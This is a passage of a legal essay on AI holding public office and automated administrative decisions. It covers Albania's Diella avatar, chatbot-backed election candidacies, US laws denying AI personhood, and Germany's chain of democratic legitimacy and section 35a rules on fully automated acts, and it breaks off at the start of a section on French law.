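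Meanwhile, the legal consequences around Diella have fallen on humans. In December 2025 the special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that runs e-Albania. Shehu reports that prosecutors were investigating alleged irregularities in the agency's tenders for digital infrastructure. The allegations do not concern anything Diella produced, but they are awkward for a project meant to remove human corruption from tendering.

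The avatar uses the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use them for one year, and only for the e-Albania assistant. She learned of the new role when she watched the presentation of the cabinet on television. She has sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the company involved in producing the avatar for €1 million in damages. She also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules, and the court set a hearing on that request for 23 February 2026. The government says her claim has no basis.

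Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data, because Albanian law protects a person's image and voice against use beyond the agreed purpose. Since the dispute is about Bisha's rights, a victory for her would not settle whether a program can be a minister, and the government could give Diella another face. Her choice of defendants is still relevant to that question, because she sued the prime minister, two public bodies and a company, but not Diella.

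### Machines on the ballot

Election officials have had an easier time than Albania's judges, because the best-known AI candidacies each came with an eligible human attached.

In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, tried to run for mayor on behalf of VIC, a chatbot he had built on an OpenAI model. Miller promised that VIC would make all the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that state law requires a candidate to be a "qualified elector", someone entitled to vote, and that a bot could not be one. The county clerk put Miller on the ballot under his own name. OpenAI cut off the bot during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use, which showed that a private company could disable the system Miller wanted to run the city. Miller received about 3 per cent of the vote in the primary.

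In Britain's general election the same year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". His software was to discuss policy with residents and collect their ideas, a panel of local people would score the proposals, and Endacott would vote in Parliament according to the results. He was a valid candidate because he was a human who met the ordinary conditions, and he himself would have been the member of Parliament if he had won. He received 179 votes.

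The two schemes differed more than their publicity suggested. Endacott proposed to follow other humans, with software as the intermediary, while Miller proposed to follow the software itself. Eligibility law treated both men the same way because it applied only to the person who would hold the seat.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have taken a different approach by denying that AI can be a legal person, though the Idaho and Utah statutes do not mention public office. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a similar list of things, which includes AI, bodies of water and plants.

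Legislators in Ohio, Missouri, Oklahoma and Tennessee have introduced similar bills. Ohio's HB 469, among the more detailed, would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent them from marrying or owning property, and bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company or other legal entity. A court might read "legal entity" broadly enough to include a city, but the other restrictions concern family and business life. Tennessee's HB 849 deals with the definition of "person", so it would affect public office only through other laws that use the word.

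These measures may matter for liability, because they make it harder for a company to blame its software as a separate wrongdoer. They add very little to the rules on who may hold office. A machine already fails citizenship and voting-age requirements, and companies have been legal persons for centuries without gaining seats in legislatures. A ban on personhood would not have stopped Rama either, since the decrees survived even though Albania's court held that Diella was not a person.

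### The human who always follows the machine

If Miller had won, Cheyenne would have had a mayor who met every legal qualification but let a chatbot make every decision. Eligibility rules would not have prevented this, because they restrict who can hold office but don't stop an officeholder from always doing what a machine proposes. A small group that controlled the machine could use such officeholders as figureheads.

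This gap would be difficult to close by tightening the qualifications for office. Politicians already follow party whips, pollsters and advisers, and some always do. A rule disqualifying anyone who lacked independent judgement would require someone to test for it, and governments would be tempted to use the test against their opponents.

The English rule against rubber-stamping provides some safeguard for executive decisions. Votes in a legislature have no equivalent safeguard, because courts do not generally ask how a member made up their mind. A member who voted as a chatbot directed would answer only to the voters, and only if they knew. Miller and Endacott told voters before the election, though the eligibility rules would not have required either man to do so.

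## How does Germany's chain of democratic legitimacy apply to software?

German constitutional law requires an unbroken series of appointments and instructions linking the people to every exercise of state authority. Lawyers call this the chain of legitimacy (*Legitimationskette*). Nobody appoints software to an office, so a program that replaces a tax clerk leaves a gap in the chain. If the program has fixed rules, tight control over those rules can probably make up for the missing person. A self-learning system is a much harder case, because nobody wrote the rules it applies.

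### Three forms of legitimation

The doctrine starts from Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution: "All state authority emanates from the people." The people exercise this authority in elections and votes, and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Becker, in *The Principle of Democracy*, notes that Article 79(3) forbids any amendment of the principle. Parliament therefore could not exempt a new technology from the principle even by changing the constitution.

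Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional scholar and judge, did not invent the doctrine but gave it its best-known form. In *Modernisation in Continuity* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), the constitutional lawyer Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff traces the term in the Federal Constitutional Court's case law to 1974, long before Böckenförde joined the Court. She thinks the idea probably came from the law on negotiable instruments such as bills of exchange. Each holder of a bill transfers the right to payment by signing it, and the last holder must show an unbroken series of signatures. Similarly, an official who refuses a tax deduction needs authority that can be traced back to the voters through an unbroken series of links.

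Böckenförde's theory has three forms of legitimation, which Brandl-Michel (2021), in *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, also uses to describe the stricter camp in the German debate:

- Institutional legitimation comes from the constitution itself, which creates the executive as a branch of the state. It explains why there may be a tax administration at all, but does not authorise any particular person or decision.
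- Personal legitimation comes from appointment. Each official owes the post to someone closer to parliament, up to a minister who answers to parliament directly.
- Substantive legitimation comes from the statutes and instructions that bind the official's decisions.

Most disputes concern personal and substantive legitimation, since every office in the executive has the same institutional legitimation.

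### The chain for a tax clerk

Suppose a music teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia works partly at a school and partly in a room at home. She wants to deduct the cost of the room from her taxable income. The law allows this only if the room is the centre of her work, and a clerk at the local tax office decides that it is not. The clerk's personal legitimation has five links:

1. Voters elect the state parliament.
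2. The parliament elects the minister-president, who heads the state government.
3. The minister-president appoints the finance minister.
4. The finance minister, or a senior official acting for the minister, appoints the head of the tax office.
5. An official with authority from the ministry appoints the clerk.

The substantive strand starts partly with different voters, because income tax law is federal. The federal parliament passes the statute, and the federal finance ministry issues guidance on it. The state ministry can give the tax office instructions, and the head of the office can correct the clerk.

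Responsibility runs in the opposite direction, from the clerk through the minister to parliament. Kley, in *Kontexte der Demokratie*, quotes the Court's explanation that officials must be able to act on the government's instructions so that the government can answer to parliament and the people for what officials do. The clerk is also personally answerable. Fadavian (2018), in *Chancen und Grenzen der algorithmischen Verwaltung im demokratischen Verfassungsstaat*, cites the civil service statute that makes officials fully responsible for the legality of their official acts.

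The fifth link is already missing in some cases. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that tax authorities may issue an assessment entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the case.

### How the Constitutional Court built the doctrine

None of the Court's three main rulings on the chain concerned software, but each affects how the doctrine would apply to it.

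In 1990 the Court struck down a Hamburg law that let foreign residents vote for the city's district assemblies. The assemblies exercised state authority and therefore needed democratic legitimation, which an election open to foreigners could not provide, according to a paper from the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's state parliament. According to an expert statement to the Landtag NRW, North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, the Court held that only the Germans living in each district could provide that legitimation.

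This ruling (BVerfGE 83, 60) defined state authority as all official action with the character of a decision. Becker explains that this includes internal acts that prepare a binding decision. A risk score that helps decide the teacher's case might therefore need legitimation even if a clerk signs the result.

The Court also held that legitimation must come from the citizens as a whole, so a program does not gain it by being popular with taxpayers. Accuracy does not provide it either. Kley describes the doctrine as an extreme version of "input legitimation", which depends on where a decision comes from and not on how good the results are. Coglianese's argument that accurate algorithms add to an agency's expertise is therefore largely irrelevant in German constitutional law, at least on the strict view.

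The 1995 ruling, BVerfGE 93, 37, concerned a Schleswig-Holstein law on public employees' rights. When an agency and its staff council disagreed about certain internal measures, a conciliation board decided, and no minister could give the board instructions. The Court found this incompatible with the principle of democracy. It asked whether personal and substantive legitimation together reached a sufficient "level" (*Legitimationsniveau*), but set no unit or threshold. Under the ruling, staff could have more say the more a measure affected their own interests and the less it affected the agency's public duties.

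For bodies with mixed membership, the Court required a double majority. Suppose a board has five members with full personal legitimation and four staff representatives, and a motion passes by six votes to three with the support of all four staff representatives and two of the other members. The decision lacks full legitimation because three of the five legitimated members opposed it. People outside the chain may take part but may not determine the outcome. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions, concludes that staff co-determination in public institutions is permissible only within limits, because every official needs both personal and substantive legitimation.

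In 2002 the Court loosened these requirements for bodies in which the people affected by a public task run it themselves. The case, BVerfGE 107, 59, concerned two water boards on the rivers Lippe and Emscher, whose compulsory members were the state, the municipalities and private companies. A reform had given employees a third of the seats on the supervisory and executive boards, which could make orders about the use of private land. The Court upheld the arrangement. As Becker reports, it reasoned that a parliamentary statute had created the boards, the employees were in a minority, and other bodies supervised their decisions.

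Becker finds the reasoning inconsistent. Parliament wanted the boards to benefit from employees' knowledge, but he argues that this justifies channels for passing on information and does not obviously justify votes.

In the headnotes to its *Lippeverband* ruling (2002), the German Federal Constitutional Court allowed departures from complete personal legitimation only outside direct state administration and local government. A tax office belongs to direct state administration, so a government that wanted to automate one could not rely on the water board ruling as a precedent without extending it considerably.

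### Software in the clerk's place

If a program decides the teacher's case, institutional legitimation is unaffected, because the tax office is still part of the executive. The effect on the other two forms depends on the kind of program.

| Who or what decides | Personal legitimation | Substantive legitimation |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk applying a fixed tax rate | Full | Strong: the statute settles the result |
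| Clerk judging where the centre of someone's work is | Full | Weaker: statute and guidance leave room for judgement |
| Fixed-rule program | None of its own; only that of the official who approves it | Strong, if officials have checked each rule against the statute |
| Self-learning system | None of its own; only that of the official who approves it | Weak: officials choose the aim and the data but do not write the rules |

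One common answer is that software is only a tool. A tax assessment is legally an act of the tax office even when software calculates it, and the head of the office holds a post in the chain of legitimacy. Fadavian, who worked for an IT provider in Aachen, takes a version of this view, regarding algorithmic systems as aids to the administration. He warns officials not to let persuasive numbers replace their own judgement.

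Attribution alone does not establish democratic legitimacy, however. The conciliation board in Schleswig-Holstein was part of the state, and its decisions took legal effect as the state's, but the Court still examined how the board's members had come to office and who could instruct them. The argument that software is merely a tool is convincing only if someone in the chain controls what the software does. An office head who has never seen a program's rules lacks the control that a clerk has over a calculator.

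A better answer is that tight substantive control can make up for the lack of a human official. Becker explains that the personal and substantive strands of legitimacy can offset each other. For example, an official may be many appointments away from parliament, but a detailed statute can compensate by leaving that official little discretion. A program that follows fixed rules has even less discretion than such an official, because it has none.

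Becker also explains that neither strand of legitimation can wholly replace the other, so even perfect rules would not be enough if the program had no personal legitimation. That legitimation can come from one link higher in the chain, where an appointed official approves the program before it goes live, answers to the minister for it and can withdraw it. On this reading, the chain has one link fewer but remains unbroken, because by approving the rules the official has in effect decided in advance how each case will end.

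This seems right for routine tax calculations. It also makes the weak human-officeholder requirement more demanding than the version in Britain's *Social Security Act 1998*, because the responsible official must know the rules and be able to change them. German legislation is broadly consistent with this reasoning. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits fully automated acts only where a legal provision allows them and the authority has no discretion.

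### When nobody wrote the rule

A self-learning system weakens both strands. Suppose the tax office trains a system on past decisions about rooms at home. The system might give weight to the teacher's postcode, the size of her claim and her age. The statute does not mention any of these as a sign of where her work is centred, and no official decided that they should count. The ministry could remove the postcode from the data, but other features might carry much the same information.

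Fadavian uses official Swiss birthdays to show how errors in a system's input multiply in its output. About 44,500 people in Switzerland are registered as born on 1 January, compared with about 20,000 on other days, mainly because officials enter that date for migrants whose date of birth is unknown. A worse problem would arise if a self-learning system treated a 1 January birthday as a warning sign. It would then count being a migrant against people, although no legislature or ministry had chosen that rule.

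A defender of such systems could fairly point out that nobody can read the rules in a clerk's head either. A clerk who judges where someone's work is centred relies on experience and may be influenced by a postcode without noticing. But this comparison concerns only the substantive strand. The clerk's discretion is constitutionally acceptable partly because the clerk has full personal legitimation, since a superior appointed that person and can demand an explanation, give new instructions or start disciplinary proceedings. A self-learning system is bound by rules as loosely as the clerk is and, like any program, has not been appointed.

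Officials could restore some substantive control by choosing what the system predicts, limiting its data and validating its results in the way Coglianese proposes. But they might still be unable to show that the system applies the statute's criterion rather than one that usually gives the same result. In *Algorithms as Judges*, Moch concludes that German law gives too little guidance on learning systems whose logic nobody can follow, and proposes documentation duties and human control bodies. French constitutional law has a specific rule on such systems.

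The other possible remedy is to return the decision to a clerk and let the system only advise. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German law has few strong barriers to decision support, which many authorities already use. But they warn that automation bias may lead civil servants to stop exercising the discretion the law gives them.

The Court devised the double-majority rule for committees, but it also suggests a way to judge this arrangement. Under the rule, participants without personal legitimation may contribute to a decision but not determine it. By analogy, a score may inform the clerk but should not settle the case. A clerk who confirms every score is formally part of the chain of legitimacy but does not control the outcome. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law generally reserves sovereign powers for civil servants, but this would not solve the problem if the civil servant only signs.

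Language models are harder to place in the table. A ministry can give a model instructions in ordinary words, much as it instructs a clerk, which resembles substantive control. But how the model responds to them depends on its training, usually by a private company. If it responds wrongly, the ministry can rewrite the instructions or stop using the model, but may not be able to find out why the mistake happened.

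### Code from private firms

The chain of democratic legitimacy applies when the state buys software. It covers all state acts, including those under private law, according to a summary of Böckenförde's theory by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation. A contract for tax software easily meets the requirement for democratic legitimacy because an appointed official signs it.

The gap arises afterwards, when the company's programmers turn the statute into code. To automate the teacher's case, someone must decide what counts as the centre of her work. It might be where she spends most hours, where she earns most money or where she does the tasks that define her profession. A clerk who chose among these readings would have personal legitimation and be subject to the ministry's instructions. But a programmer at a private firm has not been appointed to public office and does not report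 to a minister, and the ministry can instruct the firm only as far as the contract allows.

Programmers have little freedom if officials write the specification themselves and can check the code against it, but more if the specification is vague or the firm keeps the code secret. Fadavian warns that excessive faith in data shifts the power to decide public matters from the people to those who program the algorithm, supply its data and determine how officials may interpret its results. He adds that something similar happens without software when targets and performance figures leave officials hardly any choice, because whoever sets the targets then makes the decision.

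Schmees (2024), in *Rechtsschutz durch Entscheidungsarchitekturen*, treats the choices that shape a system's results before any case arises as "upstream" decisions. He bases a duty to disclose them on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees access to the courts against public authority. Disclosure would help the teacher challenge the programmer's reading of the statute. It would also let the ministry adopt that reading as its own or reject it, though it would not give the programmer personal legitimation.

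The 2002 ruling gives a software supplier little support, even though private companies were members of the water boards. The boards governed matters that concerned their own members, under a statute that gave them their powers and provided for supervision. A software company that interprets tax law affects people who have no part in running it, and it normally has no statutory power to decide anything. Becker's objection to the employees' votes also applies here. The company may well know more than the ministry about building software, which is a reason to consult it, but that expertise does not justify letting it choose what the statute means.

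### Is the chain a fiction?

Critics doubt that the chain works even when every official is human. The clerk in North Rhine-Westphalia is five links away from the voters, few of whom have ever considered how home-office rules are interpreted when voting.

Kley objects that the idea that one holder of power passes legitimacy to the next comes from monarchy, where a ruler inherited an originally God-given title within a dynasty. He also argues that the Court abandons the chain whenever it would obstruct a useful form of administration. Besides the water boards, he cites the chambers of notaries, whose instructions the Court accepted as a democratic link, and the film funding agency, where it was enough that parliament could exercise control in other ways. The Court does not explain how it chooses these substitutes. Kley concludes that the chain has become a superfluous theoretical superstructure.

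According to Brandl-Michel, pluralist scholars would recognise more sources of legitimation, including fair procedures, the participation of those affected and good results. He thinks the dispute has largely calmed down and that alternative forms of legitimation have gained at least some acceptance. Accepting these forms would make accurate software easier to defend, especially if taxpayers had a say in its design. It would help less in defending a secret system, because outsiders could neither take part in its design nor check its results.

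Lübbe-Wolff concedes that the chain has not worked as intended for quite some time, but her account of its purpose offers a reply to the critics. After 1968, student activists and others demanded that organisations be run democratically by their members, and state agencies by their employees. Böckenförde used the chain to insist that public power belongs to the citizens as a whole, not to those who work in an institution. On this account, the chain is meant to prevent anyone other than the voters from having the final say, which does not depend on voters directing every clerk.

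The reply is stronger for software than for the water boards. Employees on a water board were a visible minority, and others could count their votes. If a company's model decides tax cases and officials cannot inspect or change it, the company gains influence over every case without holding a seat. Kley's list of exceptions shows that the Court could find a way to accept such a system. But in the water-board case, the Court relied on a statute, a limited role for those outside the chain, and supervision by others. A ministry that cannot inspect or change the model would struggle to provide the limited role or the supervision.

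## Which German acts must officials perform, and which may be fully automated?

In Germany, software may issue a routine tax assessment on its own, but a human must decide on a residence permit that the law leaves to the authority's discretion. This distinction comes mainly from three statutory provisions in force since 2017. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, which is older and broader, reserves much of the state's coercive work for career civil servants, but whether it restricts the use of machines at all is uncertain.

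### Work reserved for civil servants

Under Article 33(4), the regular exercise of sovereign authority belongs, as a rule, to members of the public service who owe service and loyalty to the state under public law. These are the career civil servants (*Beamte*). Many other employees of German public bodies have ordinary employment contracts and, unlike civil servants, may strike.

The Federal Constitutional Court examined Article 33(4) in a case about a hospital in Haina, Hesse, which detained and treated offenders with psychiatric conditions (BVerfGE 130, 76). Hesse had turned the hospital into a non-profit company under a 2007 law. In April 2008, nurses forcibly secluded a patient after an aggressive outburst and told the duty doctor afterwards. The patient argued that only a public authority could order seclusion. The court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 January 2012* rejected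 his complaint but held that the article applies to private companies that exercise state powers.

The Court's translation uses "permanent" for "regular". The word refers to how long the state assigns a power, regardless of how often anyone uses it. A nurse who orders one seclusion in five years still holds the power permanently. Historically, the word excluded the work of bodies that would soon disappear, such as food agencies.

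"Sovereign authority" covers at least direct restrictions on protected liberties by command or coercion, and the Court left open how much further it extends. A tax assessment orders someone to pay, so it seems to be covered even if the term extends no further, but it is less clear whether refusing a subsidy is covered.

"As a rule" allows limited exceptions. Exceptions must not become so numerous that they are the normal case, although the Court conceded that any choice of what to count is somewhat arbitrary. Each exception also needs a reason specific to the activity. Lower wage costs alone are not enough, because that reason would apply equally to any other sovereign task. The more an activity affects fundamental rights, the harder an exception is to justify.

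Hesse had such a reason, because keeping forensic and general psychiatric hospitals in one organisation helped with recruitment and training, and many patients needed both kinds of care at different times. A public agency still owned the company completely, which removed commercial pressure. Only the senior doctors, who remained that agency's employees, could make discretionary decisions that restricted patients' rights. Nurses could act only provisionally, when danger was imminent, and had to inform the head of the hospital at once.

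In Lower Saxony, the Niedersächsischer Staatsgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 05.12.2008* (2008) had been stricter. It found a similar law incompatible with the state constitution's principle of democracy because the law let private operators' staff restrict patients' rights without a state authority having appointed them. In Hesse the company also appointed the nurses, but the head of the hospital, whom a public body had appointed, proposed candidates and could veto the management's choice.

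### Does Article 33(4) reach machines?

The 2012 judgment does not mention machines, and there is a reasonable case that Article 33(4) does not cover them. The article governs which people receive a power. If software is only an aid to officials, as Fadavian argues, the civil servant who runs it still exercises the power, and the clause imposes no further requirement. The drafters' debates on exceptions also concerned human staff, such as honorary officials. Other drafters of the period did write about machines. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer quote Article 12 of Bremen's 1947 constitution: "Man outranks technology and machines".

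On the other hand, the text of Article 33(4) does not mention private companies either. The Court included them because the state could otherwise defeat the clause's purpose by handing the work to someone else. The clause is meant to ensure that qualified, loyal and law-abiding people exercise coercive powers, partly to protect those subject to them. It also guarantees the civil service a minimum field of work. Giving all coercive decisions to software would defeat both aims as thoroughly as giving them to a company.

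Fixed-rule software can comply with the law more reliably than any nurse, since it isn't subject to strikes, fatigue or anger, but only if its rules are lawful. It applies an unlawful rule just as reliably, whereas a civil servant is personally responsible for the legality of official acts and so has a reason to question the rule.

The argument for including machines therefore seems stronger, at least where no official considers the individual case. The practical effect might be modest, because specific reasons could justify exceptions. Tax assessments, for example, are issued in very large numbers and consist largely of arithmetic on reported figures. A general shortage of staff would be a much weaker reason, because it affects nearly every public task.

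### The provisions in force since 2017

German law has separate procedural codes for general administration, tax and social benefits. When parliament modernised tax procedure in 2016, it added rules on full automation to all three.

| Provision | Applies to | Main conditions for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act | General administration | A legal provision permits it, and there is neither discretion nor a margin of judgement |
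| Section 31a, Social Code X | Social benefits | There is no reason for an official to handle the case |
| Section 155(4), Tax Code | Tax assessments and closely related acts | There is no reason for an official to handle the case |

Section 35a, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, concerns administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases. Discretion (*Ermessen*) arises once the legal conditions are met, whereas a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) concerns whether they are met. Courts largely accept the authority's assessment in areas where it has such a margin, such as the marking of an oral examination.

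Besides section 35a, an authority needs a provision in the law on its own field, such as vehicle registration, that permits automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that parliament wanted the legislature, rather than the administration, to choose suitable procedures. The tax and social codes do not require this extra provision.

Section 24(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires German authorities to investigate the facts of a case themselves. Ludwigs and Velling's *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* describes a sentence that parliament added to the section as a clarification that this duty also applies to automated procedures. If a person reports something that matters to the case and that the automated procedure would not pick up, the authority must take it into account. For example, if a car owner writes that the inspection record in the database belongs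 to another vehicle, the authority must consider the letter even though the online form has no field for this information.

The Act does not specify how someone should ask for such a check. It also contains older rules that disadvantage the people section 24 protects. Since 1976, authorities have been able to skip the hearing, and sometimes the written reasons, when they issue administrative acts with the help of automatic equipment. One leading commentary calls the exception to the duty to give written reasons dead law. That exception made some sense when computers could print little more than standard forms, but modern software can easily add an explanation.

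### A tax assessment

Suppose that one year the music teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia has only her school salary as income and claims standard allowances. The tax office's software calculates what she owes from her return and the data the office already holds, then issues the assessment without any official seeing it.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, a tax return can reach an official in three ways. The office's risk management system may flag it, staff may pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer may ask for individual treatment in a special section of the form.

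The next year she claims the room at home. An official has to consider the claim if she uses the special section to explain why the room is the centre of her work. If she leaves it blank, an official will see the return only if the system flags it or staff happen to choose it. The system's criteria are confidential, so she cannot tell how likely that is. Section 155(4) appears to require someone to judge whether a case needs a human, but a program usually makes that judgement for a return like this one.

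The automated flagging is a more serious weakness than the automated arithmetic. An error in the arithmetic appears on the assessment, where the taxpayer can find it and object. If the system wrongly fails to flag her return, she may never learn that there was anything for an official to consider.

### A residence permit

Suppose a cellist from Chile applies for a residence permit that, by law, the immigration office "may" grant. She meets the legal conditions, but the office still has to weigh her reasons for staying against the public interest in controlling immigration. Because the office has this discretion, section 35a does not allow it to fully automate the decision.

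If software refused her anyway, the consequences would be more serious than for an ordinary breach of section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars generally regard an automated act without the necessary legal basis as unlawful but not void. They treat the breach as an error of form, which a court may disregard if it clearly did not affect the outcome. The authority cannot correct the error afterwards and would have to start new proceedings. In the cellist's case, however, nobody would have exercised the discretion. This flaw in the substance of the decision may make it void, which would leave her application undecided.

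Some cases are borderline. If the facts leave only one lawful outcome, lawyers say that the discretion has shrunk to zero, and automation may then be lawful. Internal guidelines on using discretion raise a similar question. Suppose the immigration office always grants this permit to musicians with a two-year contract from a public orchestra. Software could apply that guideline to most applicants, but it might miss the unusual applicant who deserves different treatment.

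Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so parliament can depart from it in a later one. Anyone challenging a law that automated discretionary permits would have to rely on the constitution, including the chain of legitimacy and perhaps Article 33(4), or on European data protection law.

In practice, AI is more likely to help with the cellist's file than to decide it. In July 2026 the federal cabinet backed a bill to speed up asylum, visa and residence procedures with AI (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Bundeskabinett*, 2026), and by October the bill was before parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026). If an AI system only summarises the cellist's documents and suggests an answer, section 35a does not apply, because it covers only acts that a machine issues entirely by itself. If the official reads only the summary, however, a poor one could still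 determine the outcome.

### Is discretion the right dividing line?

Critics object that discretion is a poor guide to what software can do well. Some legal terms leave no discretion but are very hard to turn into rules. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Legally, such an interest either exists or does not, and a court can fully review the answer. Section 35a would therefore let a legislature automate the decision, even though no fixed-rule program could make it sensibly. The section also bars full automation of discretionary decisions that guidelines have made almost mechanical.

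Some scholars try to solve the first problem by reading section 35a as covering only simple measures, but nothing in its legislative history supports this. Others prefer the test in the tax and social codes, which authorities can adapt as technology improves. The objection is more pressing now that language models can write a plausible argument about the public interest in a particular case. The limits of deterministic programs are therefore a weak reason for drawing the line at discretion.

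The best reply is that the line depends on who is authorised to choose, not on what software can do. When a statute provides that an authority "may" act, parliament has left the choice to appointed officials who are subject to instructions. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on much the same distinction for humans in the Hesse case. Without suggesting that the company's nurses were bad at making choices, it held that they could generally restrict patients' rights only where instructions left them no discretion, because they had only limited personal legitimation.

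A test based on discretion is also fairly easy to apply, because a statute's wording usually shows whether the authority has a choice. The tax code's test is more flexible, but it can let a program decide whether a human is involved, as the music teacher's return shows.

This reply is convincing for discretion but much less so for vague legal terms. When an official decides whether a public interest prevails, that choice is hard to distinguish from discretion, even if legal doctrine calls it something else. The main safeguard for such terms is that the legislature must first pass a provision permitting automation in that field.

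### Use so far, and plans to change the law

Authorities have made little use of full automation outside tax, partly because the law is restrictive, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer. Their main examples under section 35a are vehicle registration and notices of the fee that funds public broadcasting. Parliament has permitted automation in a few other fields, including federal travel expenses and rules on batteries. Some older examples are so familiar that few people think of them as automated decisions. German lawyers class a traffic light's signals as general administrative orders, and algorithms set some motorway speed limits in real time.

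Decision support is far more common. The federal migration office, for instance, has analysed refugees' speech since 2017 to help determine where they come from.

In its *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), the federal government promises to amend the Administrative Procedure Act to encourage the use of AI, including by creating a legal basis for fully automated acts. Section 35a already permits such acts where a specific provision allows them, so the new basis would presumably be a more general permission. If so, the legislature would no longer select procedures one by one, and the safeguard for vague legal terms would be much weaker.

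The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) scheduled a bill on the Act for the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The bill would also greatly expand deemed approval, under which an application counts as granted if the authority does not answer in time. Seyfferth (2026), in *BMI plant*, reports a three-month response period, expected savings of €226 million and a cabinet date of 2 December.

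Some scholars have doubted whether an automated decision can be an administrative act, since no official intends to make it. German law evidently does not require that intention, because deemed approval produces a binding act that no human has decided to issue. But the parallel is limited, because deemed approval gives applicants what they asked for, while an automated act can also refuse them.

### Different rules in the states

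State authorities apply their own state's procedural law in many fields. Baden-Württemberg, Hamburg, Hesse, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, North Rhine-Westphalia, Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein have provisions identical to section 35a, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer.

Article 5(2) of Bavaria's 2022 Digital Act omits both the ban on automating discretion and the requirement for a specific legal provision. Instead, authorities must regularly check that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, and make the contact details easy to find. A separate article requires control and legal protection measures for AI.

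A program can be lawful when it is introduced and become outdated later. The Bavarian rules help with this problem, which section 35a does not address. They also give people someone to talk to. But a hearing is useful only if the official who holds it can change the result, and cost-effectiveness is an odd test to pair with objectivity. Bavaria gives its authorities much more freedom but requires checks, which the authorities largely carry out on themselves.

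Schleswig-Holstein follows the federal model on automated acts, but since 2014 Article 14 of its constitution has also guaranteed basic digital services and equal treatment regardless of how people choose to communicate with the authorities. Someone who applies on paper should therefore be no worse off than someone who applies online. This protects access to the administration but does not entitle anyone to a decision by a human.

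### AI agents in municipalities

Menhard (2026), in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, reports that the federal digital ministry (BMDS) has funded municipal pilots of AI agents since March 2026 through a programme called the Agentic AI Hub. BMDS's *Ergebnisbericht Agentic AI Hub* reports that 19 municipalities tested nine agent systems in 20 projects. About 400 start-ups and nearly 200 municipalities applied, according to DigitalService (2026), the federal government's software company.

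In the official descriptions, humans still make the decisions. According to the OECD, the agents check whether an application is complete, ask for missing papers, analyse the file and draft a proposal for the official who decides. On that description, an official still issues the act, so section 35a does not apply. The number of pilots shows how widely municipalities tested agents, but not how often officials changed the agents' proposals.

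The preparatory steps can still affect people. If an agent wrongly treats an application as incomplete, the applicant may wait weeks for a decision or give up. A proposal can also determine the outcome in practice. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a bank relies heavily on it.

In her article, Menhard criticises the ministry for choosing language models because they are opaque and make too many errors. Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German branch of the organisation behind Wikipedia, told her that authorities should first store their information as structured data, and could then automate many procedures with logic-based software that gives the same answer every time and shows where it came from. Such software also suits section 35a, which fits standardised decisions with traceable steps.

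Kaufmann's proposal would work well for decisions with clear rules. It would be much less useful for the cellist's permit, where the hard part is weighing her reasons. Language models are attractive in such cases, and section 35a does not limit their use as long as an official issues the decision.

The ministry justifies the agents by citing an ageing population and a shortage of skilled staff. These are good reasons to help officials with paperwork. But if agents began to issue coercive decisions themselves, and Article 33(4) covers machines, these reasons would probably be too general to justify an exception under the 2012 judgment. Members of the Bundestag have asked the government which of its federal agent projects only support staff and which involve steps directly relevant to administrative decisions.

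## What do French and Italian law reserve to human decision-makers?

French and Italian law both reserve judging to humans. A French authority may let an algorithm make an administrative decision alone if the authority controls the system well enough to explain the result. In Italy, a human must be able to check and reverse the result of an administrative decision, and since 2025 AI may only support the person who decides. Unlike section 35a in Germany, neither country's rules depend on whether the decision involves discretion. Most of the leading cases come from education, where ministries and universities have to place large numbers of teachers and students.

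### What France allowed in 2018

In 2018, the French parliament adapted the country's 1978 data protection law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and widened the exceptions to the ban on decisions based solely on automated processing. Public authorities could then decide individual cases this way, subject to safeguards.

The bill's rapporteur in the upper house wanted a narrower exception. An amendment published by the Sénat would have limited automated decisions to strictly applying legal rules to facts that someone had already established and legally classified by other means. This is close to the German approach. For example, a program could have applied an income ceiling, but a person would have had to decide whether two flatmates counted as a couple. The final law dropped this limit but kept the rapporteur's proposal that an automated decision be void if it does not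 disclose that an algorithm produced it.

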